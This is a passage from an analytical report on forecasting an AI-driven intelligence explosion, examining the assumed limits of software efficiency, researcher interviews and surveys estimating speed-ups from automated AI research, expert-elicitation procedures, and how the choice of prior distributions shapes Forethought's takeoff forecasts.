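Other technologies have improved by larger factors. A commenter noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that early transistors were much worse than what evolution had produced, and he tried a comparison that starts from the brain. The brain performs about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, and Landauer's bound, a physical limit on ordinary computing, allows perhaps 3 × 10^19, which is almost six OOMs more. An evolved system can therefore be very far from a physical limit, but this limit is on energy, and there is no known equivalent for how much a system can learn from each operation.

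Other modellers chose their limits with even less explanation. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's 2023 model lets software become 10^12 times as efficient as at the start of the simulation. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, limits the gain to 10^4, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. If software improves by one order of magnitude every two years and full automation comes in 2030, GATE would have only one or two orders of magnitude left by then. Its developers don't claim that it predicts well after full automation, so its default limit is not good evidence that an intelligence explosion would be small.

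Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also doubt that an explosion would go far, but for a different reason. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise their argument, r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiment compute and data. If r starts above 1, it soon falls below, and the total gain in efficiency is less than tenfold, even if the limits of software are 16 OOMs away.

Their view is closer to Forethought's median than it first appears. If r starts at 1.2 and falls linearly to 0 at the limits, it reaches 1 a sixth of the way there. Progress therefore accelerates for 1 OOM if the limits are 6 OOMs away, and for 2.7 OOMs if they are 16 away. Forethought expects progress to continue for several OOMs mainly because the initial speed-up makes research much faster, and progress stays fast for a while after it stops accelerating. The disagreement is therefore mostly about experiment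 compute, and a better estimate of the limits would do little to settle it.

### Which conclusions depend on the limits

To use the limits in its simulation, Forethought has to convert OOMs into doublings of software. Eleven OOMs is 36 doublings of training efficiency, the number used for the peak speeds given earlier for different paths of r. Some of Forethought's own simulations require more, because they fit ten years of AI progress into one. That takes 80 doublings in Forethought's unit, since software doubles every three months and provides only half of all progress. Even 16 OOMs would be only 53 doublings of training efficiency.

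Forethought equates each OOM with one year of AI progress, or eight doublings, so its median distance is 88 doublings. The choice of unit matters more here than most of the arguments about the seven gains. If r falls in a straight line, this choice raises the peak from 1.1 to 1.3 times the initial pace for a run that starts at r = 1.2, and from 6 to about 75 times for a run that starts at r = 2.5.

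The table shows how many years of ordinary AI progress happen in the first year, using eight doublings per OOM, an initial speed-up of 8 and Forethought's median value of p.

| Starting r | Limits 6 OOMs away | 11 OOMs away | 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 2.5 | 5.9 years | 10.4 years | 14.9 years |

The distance to the limits of software hardly affects the first year if returns are low, but it largely determines the result if returns are high, because software then gets close to its limits within the year. Davidson found the same pattern when he raised the top of the human-to-limits range from 10 to 16 OOMs. The probability of more than three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the probability of more than ten years rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the probability of more than 15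 years within four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

The exact limit also matters little to Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, as long as it is distant. In their scenario, AI eventually speeds up research a million-fold, but they say the story would be basically the same if the speed-up stopped at 1,000, since by then AI would already be close to superintelligence. A model doesn't need a limit just to avoid infinite growth, because Ord's proposed minimum generation time would also prevent it.

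In Forethought's calculation, whether progress accelerates at all depends on how far away the limits are. The last step in its estimate lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2, on the assumption that the limits are ten OOMs away. If they were only seven OOMs away, that step would lower r to just under 1, and progress would slow down from the start. A modeller who changes the distance to the limits therefore needs to recalculate the starting value of r.

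The limits of software matter most for whether better software alone could produce superintelligence. By Greenblatt's conversion, AI at the level of the best human in a profession needs 8.3 OOMs to surpass that human by twice the gap between the best and the median. Forethought treats every distance to the limits from 6 to 16 OOMs as equally likely, which gives a 77% chance that they are more than 8.3 OOMs away. At 1 SD per OOM, the chance that the limits are far enough away is 60%. Both figures are too high for a forecast of the first year or two, because research slows down as software approaches its limits and the last OOM or two could take very long. They also assume that compute stays fixed. If companies keep adding chips, superintelligence could arrive even if software reaches its limits first.

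## Asking researchers about speed-ups from AI that does not yet exist

A takeoff model also needs a starting speed. In the Forethought model, this depends on the initial speed-up from AI that does all the research. No company has such an AI, so modellers have asked researchers to imagine having one, then adjusted and combined their answers.

### Five interviews from March 2024

Two of the estimates come from the same study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which is based on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers found these people through their own professional networks and think the group mostly represents researchers who expect fast progress.

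Each researcher had to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee. Each copy could do anything that employee could do at a computer, 30 times as fast. This is the same 900-fold increase in labour as in Forethought's definition of ASARA. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra compute to run the copies.

The interviewers first asked how long a real project that had taken at least a month would take at the imagined company, and what would stop it from going even faster. They then asked how long AI would take to improve by as much as it otherwise would in 3, 10 and 30 years. Later they read out a list of possible gains (experiments without bugs, better experiment design, smaller experiments, and better allocation of people and chips) and asked how large each would be.

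The table compares the two sets of answers. The middle column is the number of years of ordinary progress divided by the number of years each researcher thought that progress would take. The last column is the product of the four separate gains.

| Researcher | Overall speed-up, asked outright | Separate gains multiplied together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | More than 3 times (some answers were in words) |
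| 3 | 20 times | 400 to 20,000 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 4 to 25 times, plus a "massive" but unquantified gain from smaller experiments |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

The middle column gives ranges mainly because the speed-up depended on the length of the period. Researcher 4 thought three years of progress would take less than four months, but ten years of progress would take three or four years. Researchers 1 and 5 instead expected a larger speed-up over longer periods. A takeoff model needs the pace on the first day, which the interviewers never asked for. The geometric mean across researchers is about 5 whether it uses each person's shortest period or their longest.

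Forethought doubles the fivefold speed-up in overall AI progress to get a tenfold speed-up in software, because it assumes that software provides half of all AI progress. With compute still growing at its old rate, as in the interviews, the exact software speed-up would be ninefold, since the average of 9 and 1 is 5.

### Why the separate answers give 14

Multiplying together each researcher's separate gains gives overall speed-ups with a geometric mean of 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the researchers' separate answers typically imply a much larger speed-up than their direct ones. But researcher 1's two answers roughly agree, and researcher 5's separate gains multiply to less than half of the smallest speed-up that researcher gave directly.

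Most of the gap comes from researcher 3, who thought, with great uncertainty, that better allocation alone could speed up a project by 10 to 100 times. If we take that person's combined answer to be 2,800, the geometric midpoint of their range, the other four have a mean of about 3.7, compared with about 3.5 when asked outright. The study therefore shows that a different question can change one person's answer enormously, but not how much it changes answers in general.

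The multiplied total is also questionable because most of the separate answers were about only the experimental part of a project, and because the gains may overlap. Suppose bugs ruin half of a company's experiments, and half of the experiments aren't worth running. If these faults occur independently, only a quarter of the experiments are useful, so fixing both faults gives a fourfold gain. If they affect the same experiments, half are already useful and the gain is only twofold.

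The order of the questions may have mattered too. The researchers had just talked about bottlenecks when they estimated the overall speed-up. Before the separate estimates, they heard a list of ways around the compute bottleneck, but no list of things that could go wrong. One researcher did worry that thousands of copies would "create more work for each other", for example by reviewing one another's code. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in the 1990s that people tend to judge an event more probable when its description spells out the ways it could happen. A list of gains could similarly raise estimates of speed-ups.

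Another interviewee was glad to hear that others saw compute as a bottleneck, because a software-only singularity sounded "terrifying". Either the others' views or the interviewee's apparent hope for a particular answer could have influenced the estimate, depending on when the conversation took place.

Modellers who make their own lists have the same difficulty. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied four gains and one loss to get a speed-up of 5.8 from a superhuman coder, and settled on 5. They multiplied that 5 by six more gains and another loss to get 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they said "feels too high". Both lists include "flexible prioritization", which means moving chips quickly to the most important project. Each gain a modeller thinks of raises the estimate.

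### Working from a shortage of compute

Another estimate comes from asking researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their compute, a question closer to their experience. Forethought says that the AI 2027 modellers interviewed AI researchers, who expected 40% slower progress, and that this implies a 21-fold speed-up from ASARA.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe weaker evidence. They held an informal poll of six AI safety researchers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The median answer was that work would go at 0.6 times its present speed, which is indeed 40% slower, and the answers ranged from 0.2 to 1. But Kokotajlo and Lifland thought frontier research needed more compute than these people's work, so they lowered the figure to 0.4, or 60% slower. They then reached 21 as follows:

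- A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Extending the poll result from a tenth to a thirtieth, they estimated that each hour of thought would produce 22% as much progress. Thirty times 22% is about 7.
- Having 30 times as many researchers would raise progress by another factor of 3, with a range of 1.5 to 6. They guessed this after brainstorming what the extra researchers could do.

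The modellers' adjustment to the poll halves the estimated speed-up, to 21. If each tenfold cut in compute has the same proportional effect, the unadjusted answer of 0.6 gives a speed-up of 42, and the lowest and highest answers in the poll give 8 and 90. The adjustment is reasonable for people who use little compute, but it makes the estimate of 21 depend at least as much on the modellers' opinion as on the poll.

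The same six people thought that ten times more compute would speed them up by a factor of only 1.18, whereas a tenth of the compute would slow them down by a factor of 1.67. Compute therefore seems to matter more as it becomes scarcer, and a thirtyfold cut could slow them down more than their answer about a tenfold cut suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for a little of this, since a constant proportional effect would have given 26% instead of 22%.

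For a superhuman AI researcher, they also roughly halved the result because copies of one AI may share the same blind spots. Forethought's figure of 21 does not include that penalty. This fits the interviews, in which the copies were of many different employees, but a real company would probably run many copies of a few models. Applying the penalty to ASARA would lower the figure to about 10.

### Asking how much slower a worse company would be

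Researchers may find it easier to imagine losing labour than having 900 times as much. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares a normal AI company that works for a year with a slow company that has one week. The slow company has the same total compute, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than the normal company's median researcher. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's progress.

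The automated company in their comparison has 50 times as much time as the normal one and 50 times as many workers, all world-class. Greenblatt argues that if the step down from the normal company makes progress at least ten times slower, the step up to the automated one should make it at least about ten times faster, and his best guess is 20 times. Because these AIs match the best human researchers, his estimate describes something closer to a superhuman AI researcher than to ASARA.

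Forethought instead asks how much slower progress would be at a company with one-thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking at one-thirtieth the speed. It gives no number, but suggests that anyone who expects a large slowdown should also expect a large speed-up from ASARA.

That is true if labour and compute combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, where multiplying labour by a given number raises output by the same factor that dividing labour by it lowers output. It can be badly wrong at other elasticities of substitution. The next table uses the CES function from earlier, with equal weights, fixed compute and a crowding exponent of 0.6.

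| σ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with 1/900 of the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times faster | 39 times slower |
| 0.71 | 2.6 times faster | 23 times slower |
| 1 | 7.7 times faster | 7.7 times slower |
| 2 | 27 times faster | 2.2 times slower |

In these cases, the company that loses most from having fewer researchers gains least from having more. By contrast, if σ is 1, raising labour's weight from a half to two-thirds increases both the slowdown from fewer researchers and the speed-up from more, from 7.7 times to 15 times. Someone who answers "20 times slower" might therefore think that labour is very important, or that compute can't replace it, and these beliefs lead to opposite forecasts. Modellers need to ask about both fewer and more researchers to tell which belief is behind the answer.

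Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this objection with wheat, which suffers greatly from a lack of water but gains little from a large surplus. They doubt the objection matters much for AI, because research compute has changed by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without either input becoming useless.

Like the slower version of OpenAI in the debate over compute, their slow company is a good argument against a sudden stop at the human level. It is a weaker argument against σ below 1, because the gains from each step up then shrink gradually, wherever a company starts. Companies also organise their work around the mix of people and chips they have, so an abrupt change in either direction is disruptive at first. This disruption makes the imagined slowdown larger and the speed-up smaller.

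### The estimates and Forethought's choice

| Method | AI that people had to imagine | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Five researchers, asked outright | ASARA | 10 |
| The same five, asked about separate gains | ASARA | 28 |
| Poll on reduced compute, with further guesses | ASARA | 21 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of gains | Superhuman coder | 5 |
| Their longer list | Superhuman AI researcher | 417 |
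| Slower company | ASARA | No number from Forethought |
| Cobb-Douglas equation | ASARA | 15 |
| Forethought's choice | ASARA | 2 to 32, median 8 |

The Cobb-Douglas figure of 15 follows from Forethought's existing assumptions. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Crowding reduces only the second factor, because faster thinkers get in each other's way no more than slow ones do. Applying the crowding exponent to the whole 900-fold increase in labour gives the 7.7 in the previous table. If labour's weight were a third instead of a half, Forethought's method would give about 6.

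The figures are less independent than they look. Two come from the same five people, and the figures of 21, 5 and 417 all depend on guesses by Kokotajlo and Lifland. The methods behind their estimate of a 25-fold speed-up for a superhuman AI researcher also overlap. They say two of these methods "surprisingly converged", at 26 and 24, but both include the same 2.5-fold gain for raising all staff to the level of the best. The method that gave 24 also uses the five interviews, so it can't serve as a separate check on them.

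The four estimates for ASARA have a geometric mean of 17, about twice Forethought's median of 8. Forethought chose a lower figure because weaker AIs would already have found some of the easier improvements. In its model, with β at 0.25, the initial speed-up falls from 15 to 8 if earlier AI has brought forward about 3.6 doublings of software, or 11 months of progress at the old rate. That much early progress is plausible for the years just before full automation, so a median of 8 is reasonable for someone who accepts the other assumptions. The lower bound of 2 is harder to defend, because it excludes the speed-up of 1.5 that the model would give at σ = 0.5.

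### A forecast with a deadline

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts (people with experience in AI or in forecasting it) and ten superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions on other subjects). Respondents estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

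The question is stricter than it sounds. If progress in 2027 were normal, 2028 would need five years' worth of progress for the two-year period to qualify. If physical compute kept growing at its old rate and software made up half of progress, software would need to advance five times as fast as before. A forecaster could therefore expect a large speed-up from automated research and still give a low answer, because automation might come too late.

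The survey also asked for probabilities if AI passed certain tests, to separate timing from speed. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the median probability was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Assuming scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks lasting about a day, changed the forecasts little because many participants already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

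These answers can also be checked for consistency. Someone who gives an 8% chance of acceleration overall, but 18% if AI passes the month-long test, can't consistently give AI more than a 44% chance of passing. The experts' median barely changed, which would make sense if they were almost sure AI would pass or thought the test had little to do with acceleration. But medians can hide how individuals' answers differ between questions, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the next.

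The survey condition closest to ASARA was that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that condition, the experts surveyed thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. For comparison, Forethought's range of 2 to 32 gives a two-in-three chance that software progress starts out at least five times as fast. METR calls the survey results only suggestive, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions and may have understood the definitions differently.

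### Whether people can judge speed-ups at all

Even people who use an AI tool every day can misjudge how much it helps them. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving was 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

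METR later repeated the trial with newer tools. Developers from the original study needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. By then, many developers were avoiding tasks they might have to do without AI. This probably removed the tasks where AI helped most, so the measured gains may be too small. As AI becomes more useful, modellers need this comparison more, but it becomes less reliable because fewer people are willing to work without AI.

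The gains of 1.4 to 2 times mentioned earlier were self-reported in METR's May 2026 survey. In the first trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents made the same error, their true gains would be 0.9 to 1.3 times. This correction is only an illustration, since the respondents were not the developers in the trial and used better tools, but it shows why the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic staff can't count as a measurement.

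An error of this size matters much less for the initial speed-up. Dividing Forethought's tenfold estimate by 1.5 gives about 7, which is close to its median and well within its range. The more serious worry is that the error could be any size. The developers in METR's trial misjudged work they had just finished with the tools they were asked about. Nobody has worked at a company with 900 times as much labour, so researchers can't correct a mistaken impression of one from experience.

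Larger surveys don't remove this problem, because many people can respond to the same wording in the same way. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart. Researchers also tend to give later dates when they estimate the probability for a given year than when they name the year for a given probability.

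Researchers probably know more about how they work now than about how much a future AI would speed them up. Interviewees in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described spending less of a project on planning and forming hypotheses than on coding and debugging. Their predictions of the pace of automation differed greatly. A modeller could ask researchers how they divide their time, then calculate the speed-up separately. For example, someone who spends 60% of a project on engineering would finish it 2.5 times as fast if engineering took no time.

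Kokotajlo and Lifland raise a limit of this approach in reply to sceptics. AI could also choose better experiments, and the way researchers now divide their time doesn't cap that gain. A modeller would still need to make a separate judgement about research taste, but it would be clear which part of the estimate depended on that judgement.

### A procedure for asking

Risk analysts have developed formal methods for using expert judgement when data are scarce. In Roger Cooke's method, experts also answer calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst gives more weight to experts whose stated probabilities match the results and whose ranges are narrow. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts give their judgements privately, discuss their differences with a facilitator, and then agree on what a rational observer of the discussion would believe. A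 modeller could combine the two methods to estimate the initial speed-up.

1. **Define the AI.** State how many copies there are, how fast they think, how able they are and how much they differ. Forethought considered definitions from a tenfold to a 100,000-fold increase in labour. If the increase comes equally from speed and numbers, its equation gives speed-ups from 2.5 to 100 over that span.
2. **Fix compute and the baseline.** Say whether experiment compute stays constant, whether the answer covers only software, and which year's pace it should be compared with. Ask about the first month, before any feedback.
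3. **Ask calibration questions.** Useful ones include the results of unpublished productivity trials, or how much a team slowed down when it lost some of its chips.
4. **Ask for a range.** Get the lowest and highest plausible values before the central one, so that the central value doesn't act as an anchor.
5. **Ask in both directions.** Ask about more labour and less labour, and about the total gain and its parts. Change the order between experts, and include possible losses in the list of parts.
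6. **Reconcile the answers.** Show each expert what their answers imply together, and let them revise whichever they trust least. Researcher 3 could have said whether 20 or 400 was closer to the truth.
7. **Discuss, then ask again in private.** The discussion should be about reasons, such as whether small experiments are informative, and experts shouldn't hear other people's numbers before giving their own.
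8. **Combine the answers and publish them all.** The average alone hides how much it depends on one person.

The last step matters a great deal with only five people. Dropping researcher 3 lowers the software estimate from 10 to about 7, and dropping researcher 1 raises it to about 13. The averaging method also matters. If each person's answers for different periods are first reduced to a geometric midpoint, the median across the five people implies a software speed-up of about 9, the geometric mean about 10 and the ordinary mean about 14.

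### What fails when nobody can check the answer

Calibration questions can reveal overconfidence quickly. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the right answer for only five of ten questions, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than 0.2% of the time. But calibration questions can only cover conditions that someone has already observed. A researcher who accurately predicts the effect of losing half the chips may be no better than anyone else at predicting the effect of 900 times the labour. Weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions would then reward the wrong skill, so it is easier to justify weighting them equally after removing obviously careless answers.

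An expert can learn to give wider ranges after seeing the answers to calibration questions, but nobody knows how much wider the ranges should be for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Group discussion can correct a misunderstanding about the question, but it can't reveal an error that everyone shares, such as underestimating how well AIs could learn from small experiments.

Defining the AI, holding compute fixed and checking the answers for consistency all remain useful, because they don't require a known outcome. An expert's answers could be consistent and still all be wrong. But if answers conflict, the modeller can tell that at least one is wrong before using any of them in a forecast.

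Companies could also test part of their researchers' judgement. Before a trial with ten times as much AI labour and fixed compute, they could ask the researchers to predict the result, and to predict what would happen with 900 times as much labour and the same compute. Within months, the trial would show whether the first predictions were right and which researchers had reasoned correctly about the compute bottleneck. That is a better guide to the accuracy of their 900-fold predictions than their seniority or confidence.

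## Choosing a probability distribution when nothing anchors the value

Once modellers have collected estimates of an input, they must turn them into a prior distribution from which a Monte Carlo simulation can draw values. Analysts usually correct a prior later by using Bayes' rule to take account of data. They multiply the prior probability of each value by the probability of the observed data if that value were true, then rescale the results to add up to 1. With enough data, analysts who started with very different priors end up with similar distributions.

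If no data bear on the parameter, updating multiplies the prior probability of every value by the same number, and rescaling restores the original probabilities. The forecast then depends directly on the prior the analyst chose. Forethought, for example, gives a probability of about 60% that software progress will accelerate after the initial speed-up. That figure comes from the prior rather than the simulation, because progress in its model accelerates only if r is above 1, and 58% of the distribution it chose for r lies above 1.

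Choosing a prior involves decisions about:

- the scale, since 1 to 2 could be as likely as 2 to 3 (equal steps) or as likely as 2 to 4 (equal ratios);
- the bounds, if there are any;
- the shape between the bounds, which could be flat or peaked;
- the tails, or how quickly the probability falls for extreme values;
- dependence, since a high value of one parameter may make a high value of another more likely.

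Forethought uses flat distributions with hard bounds for all four parameters. The initial speed-up (2 to 32), r (0.4 to 3.6) and p (0.15 to 0.6) have log-uniform distributions, which give equal ratios equal probability. The distance to the limits of software (6 to 16 OOMs) has a uniform distribution, so intervals of equal width are equally likely. The simulation draws each parameter independently. Someone could accept all four ranges and still disagree with any of these choices.

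### One range for r, three forecasts

Suppose a modeller knows only that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6. The table shows the probability that r exceeds 1 under three priors. The arithmetic is original to this report, as are later calculations in this section without a cited source.

| What the modeller spreads evenly | Calculation | Chance that r is above 1 | Median r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logarithm of r | ln 3.6 / ln 9 = 1.281 / 2.197 | 58% | 1.2 |
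| r | (3.6 − 1) / (3.6 − 0.4) = 2.6 / 3.2 | 81% | 2.0 |
| 1/r | (1 − 0.278) / (2.5 − 0.278) = 0.722 / 2.222 | about 33% | 0.72 |

In the last row, 1/r runs from 1/3.6 to 1/0.4, and it is below 1 when r is above 1. Using 1/r is a natural way to describe returns because it is the number of times cumulative research has to double for software to double once. The equation for doubling times also uses r in this form.

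A modeller could present any of these priors as an expression of ignorance, yet one makes acceleration very likely and another makes it unlikely, with no disagreement about evidence. Always using log-uniform priors doesn't remove the problem, because the result still depends on which quantity is given the prior. For example, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, a factor between 1.2 and 5.7 over this range. A log-uniform prior on that factor again gives a 33% probability of acceleration, because the factor's logarithm is proportional to 1/r, while a uniform prior on it gives 18%.

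### Bertrand's paradox

The principle of indifference, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the rule that alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to favour one of them. It works well for the six faces of a die but can give contradictory answers for continuous quantities. Bas van Fraassen's example, discussed in Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2006), is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The chance that a cube's side is under 1 cm is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all surface areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

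The best-known case dates from 1888, when the mathematician Joseph Bertrand compared the length of a random chord of a circle with the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability that the chord is longer is 1/3 if one picks a point on the circumference and then a random direction, 1/2 if one picks a random distance from the centre along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the circle. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference.

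The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the question had a single answer. The problem doesn't mention the circle's size, position or orientation, so he argued that the probability shouldn't depend on them, and derived 1/2 from that requirement. He also threw long straws at a circle on the floor and got matching results. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries can lead to any of Bertrand's three answers, depending on how one imagines selecting the chord. Jaynes's experiment therefore confirms 1/2 only for chords selected by throwing straws.

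Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, replies instead that Bertrand's question is vague and that each clear version has its own answer. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, rejects both replies and considers the paradox unresolved. Norton keeps the principle of indifference but denies that complete ignorance is a probability distribution. Someone who knew nothing about r would believe "r is above 1" as much as "r is between 1 and 2". A probability distribution can give both claims equal probability only if it gives zero probability to values above 2.

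The problem with r is most similar to an example from Richard von Mises. A glass holds water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water lies in the same range, and there is no reason to treat the two ratios differently. Norton shows that a log-uniform prior preserves this symmetry and a uniform prior does not. r has the same structure, because r/1.2 and its inverse both range from 1/3 to 3.

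Many distributions besides the log-uniform pass this test, including any bell curve centred on 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, so passing it does not prove that a log-uniform prior on r is correct. The centre also comes from evidence about past research, not from symmetry. Moving the centre of the same ninefold range from 1.0 to 1.7 would raise the chance that r exceeds 1 from 50% to 74%. Both centres appeared earlier as defensible results of small changes to the estimate. Jaynes conceded in 1973 that the wine problem has so many symmetries that no distribution can satisfy them all.

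Marinoff's reply is the most useful in practice because it draws attention to how r was estimated. Forethought started with a measured return and multiplied it by a series of uncertain factors. Errors in those factors multiply, which is a much better reason to use a logarithmic scale than ignorance is. However, several independent errors together tend towards a bell curve on that scale (a lognormal distribution), which favours a peaked prior over a flat one. If 90% of a lognormal prior lies between 0.4 and 3.6, the chance that r exceeds 1 is 61%, so the shape matters little for this question, though it matters more for extreme outcomes.

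### What speaks for each kind of prior

The statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended a log-uniform prior for positive quantities of unknown size. Its density is proportional to 1/x, and it keeps the same form whether the quantity is expressed as x, 1/x or any other power of x. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) derives such priors from changes of units, on the grounds that someone ignorant of a duration should have the same prior in minutes as in seconds. That argument doesn't apply to r or the initial speed-up, which have no units and for which the value 1 has a special meaning.

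Jeffreys' density also needs bounds, because otherwise the total probability is infinite, and the choice of bounds strongly affects the result. Lowering the bottom of the range for r from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the chance of acceleration from 58% to 36%. Keeping the bottom at 0.4 and raising the top from 3.6 to 10 increases the chance from 58% to 72%.

The principle of maximum entropy is a more general rule. The modeller lists what is known and chooses the most spread-out distribution consistent with it. Jaynes requires this information to be testable, meaning that a definite procedure can determine whether a proposed distribution agrees with it. A specified mean and variance for the logarithm of r meet this requirement and give a lognormal distribution for r. For a continuous quantity, the modeller must first choose the scale on which to measure spread. If only the bounds are known, a modeller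 who works with r gets a uniform prior, while one who works with its logarithm gets a log-uniform prior. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, conclude that the principle solves the chord problem no better than indifference does. The principle is useful in practice because modellers have to write down their constraints to apply it.

Modellers can also use a reference class, a group of similar cases whose results are known. The five areas of software research described earlier had estimated returns of 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6 and 3.5. Forethought's adjustments lower 1.4 to 1.2, and lowering the other four by the same proportion gives 0.7, 0.9, 1.4 and 3.0. Three of the five adjusted returns, or 60%, are above 1. That share is close to the log-uniform figure, but each area accounts for 20 percentage points of it, and some of the differences between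 areas are probably measurement error.

Estimates from a broader class would be much more spread out. Estimates of r are about 0.3 for the American economy and about 7 for computer hardware, so even after the same adjustment they lie outside the range of 0.4 to 3.6. To avoid choosing a class because of the answer it gives, a modeller should decide in advance which features matter, such as the field's maturity and its need for costly experiments. The class should then include every field that has those features and a usable estimate. If a second reasonable class gives a very different answer, the prior should be wide enough to include both answers.

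A mixture of distributions suits cases where people disagree about how research works. For r, they disagree mainly about experiment compute. If labour and compute are hard to substitute, with σ at 0.71, Forethought's median r would fall to about 0.15 after the 900-fold jump in labour. A modeller could draw from this bottleneck model in 30% of runs and from Forethought's in the other 70%. Counting no acceleration in the bottleneck runs, the chance of acceleration would be 0.7 × 58%, or 41%. A 14% weight on the bottleneck model would be enough to lower the chance from 58% to 50%.

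The weight is still a guess, but about a question that people can debate and trials could help answer. A mixture also keeps each model's parameters together, so a bottleneck run has a small initial speed-up as well as a low r. For these reasons, a mixture describes the uncertainty about r better than any single curve.

When the only source is expert judgement, modellers usually ask for a few percentiles and fit a curve to them. Those percentiles barely constrain the tails. Suppose an expert gives 2, 8 and 32 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the initial speed-up. A log-uniform prior that fits these answers stops at 37. A lognormal prior gives a 0.7% chance of a speed-up above 64, and a curve with fatter tails (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, on a logarithmic scale) gives 1.9%. The modeller can only choose among them by asking the expert about speed-ups above 64.

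Modellers who can't defend a single prior can use a set of them, an approach known as imprecise probability. They run the forecast with every prior in the set and report the lowest and highest probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls the lower and upper envelopes. For the three priors on r, these are 33% and 81%. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that sets of probabilities can solve van Fraassen's factory puzzle.

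New evidence updates every prior in the set. If an experiment's result were four times as likely with r above 1 as with r below it, the range of 33% to 81% would become 66% to 95%. But a set can be so broad that evidence hardly moves it, a well-known difficulty that Vallinder examines in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. A set of every possible prior, for example, includes some so extreme that no realistic amount of evidence would change them much. Bradley replies that this inertia is no problem for a large class of sets. A modeller who uses three or four named priors also avoids it, though someone else may reasonably object to the priors chosen.

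### Parameters that depend on one another

In the Forethought model, p equals λα and r equals λα/β, where λ measures crowding, α is labour's weight in research, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. The simulation draws r and p independently. In an appendix, Forethought considers the objection that it should draw λα and β instead, because they are more fundamental. For a given r, a draw with a higher p must also have a higher β, even though a greater weight on labour is no reason for ideas to be harder to find.

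The choice affects how sharply progress accelerates. Each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 2^(p − β). The table compares the two procedures at three values of p, leaving out the gradual fall in r.

| p | r stays at 1.2 | β stays at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Pace doubles every 40 doublings of software | Pace halves every 10 doublings (r = 0.6) |
| 0.3 | Pace doubles every 20 doublings | Pace doubles every 20 doublings (r = 1.2) |
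| 0.6 | Pace doubles every 10 doublings | Pace doubles every 3 doublings (r = 2.4) |

Forethought defends its procedure by pointing out that its best evidence is about r, which it estimates from the ratio of software growth to research growth. If that ratio implies that r is 2, someone who raises their estimate of λα should also raise β to keep r at 2. The American productivity data support this reasoning, since they constrain the ratio λ/β fairly well but λ itself hardly at all.

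The defence works for λ but not for α. The historical ratio is an estimate of λ/β, and the modeller multiplies it by α to get r. A higher α therefore raises both r and p without changing β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, raising α from a third to two-thirds increases p from 0.2 to 0.4 and r from 0.8 to 1.6. The initial speed-up, calculated by Forethought's method, also rises from about 6 to 38.
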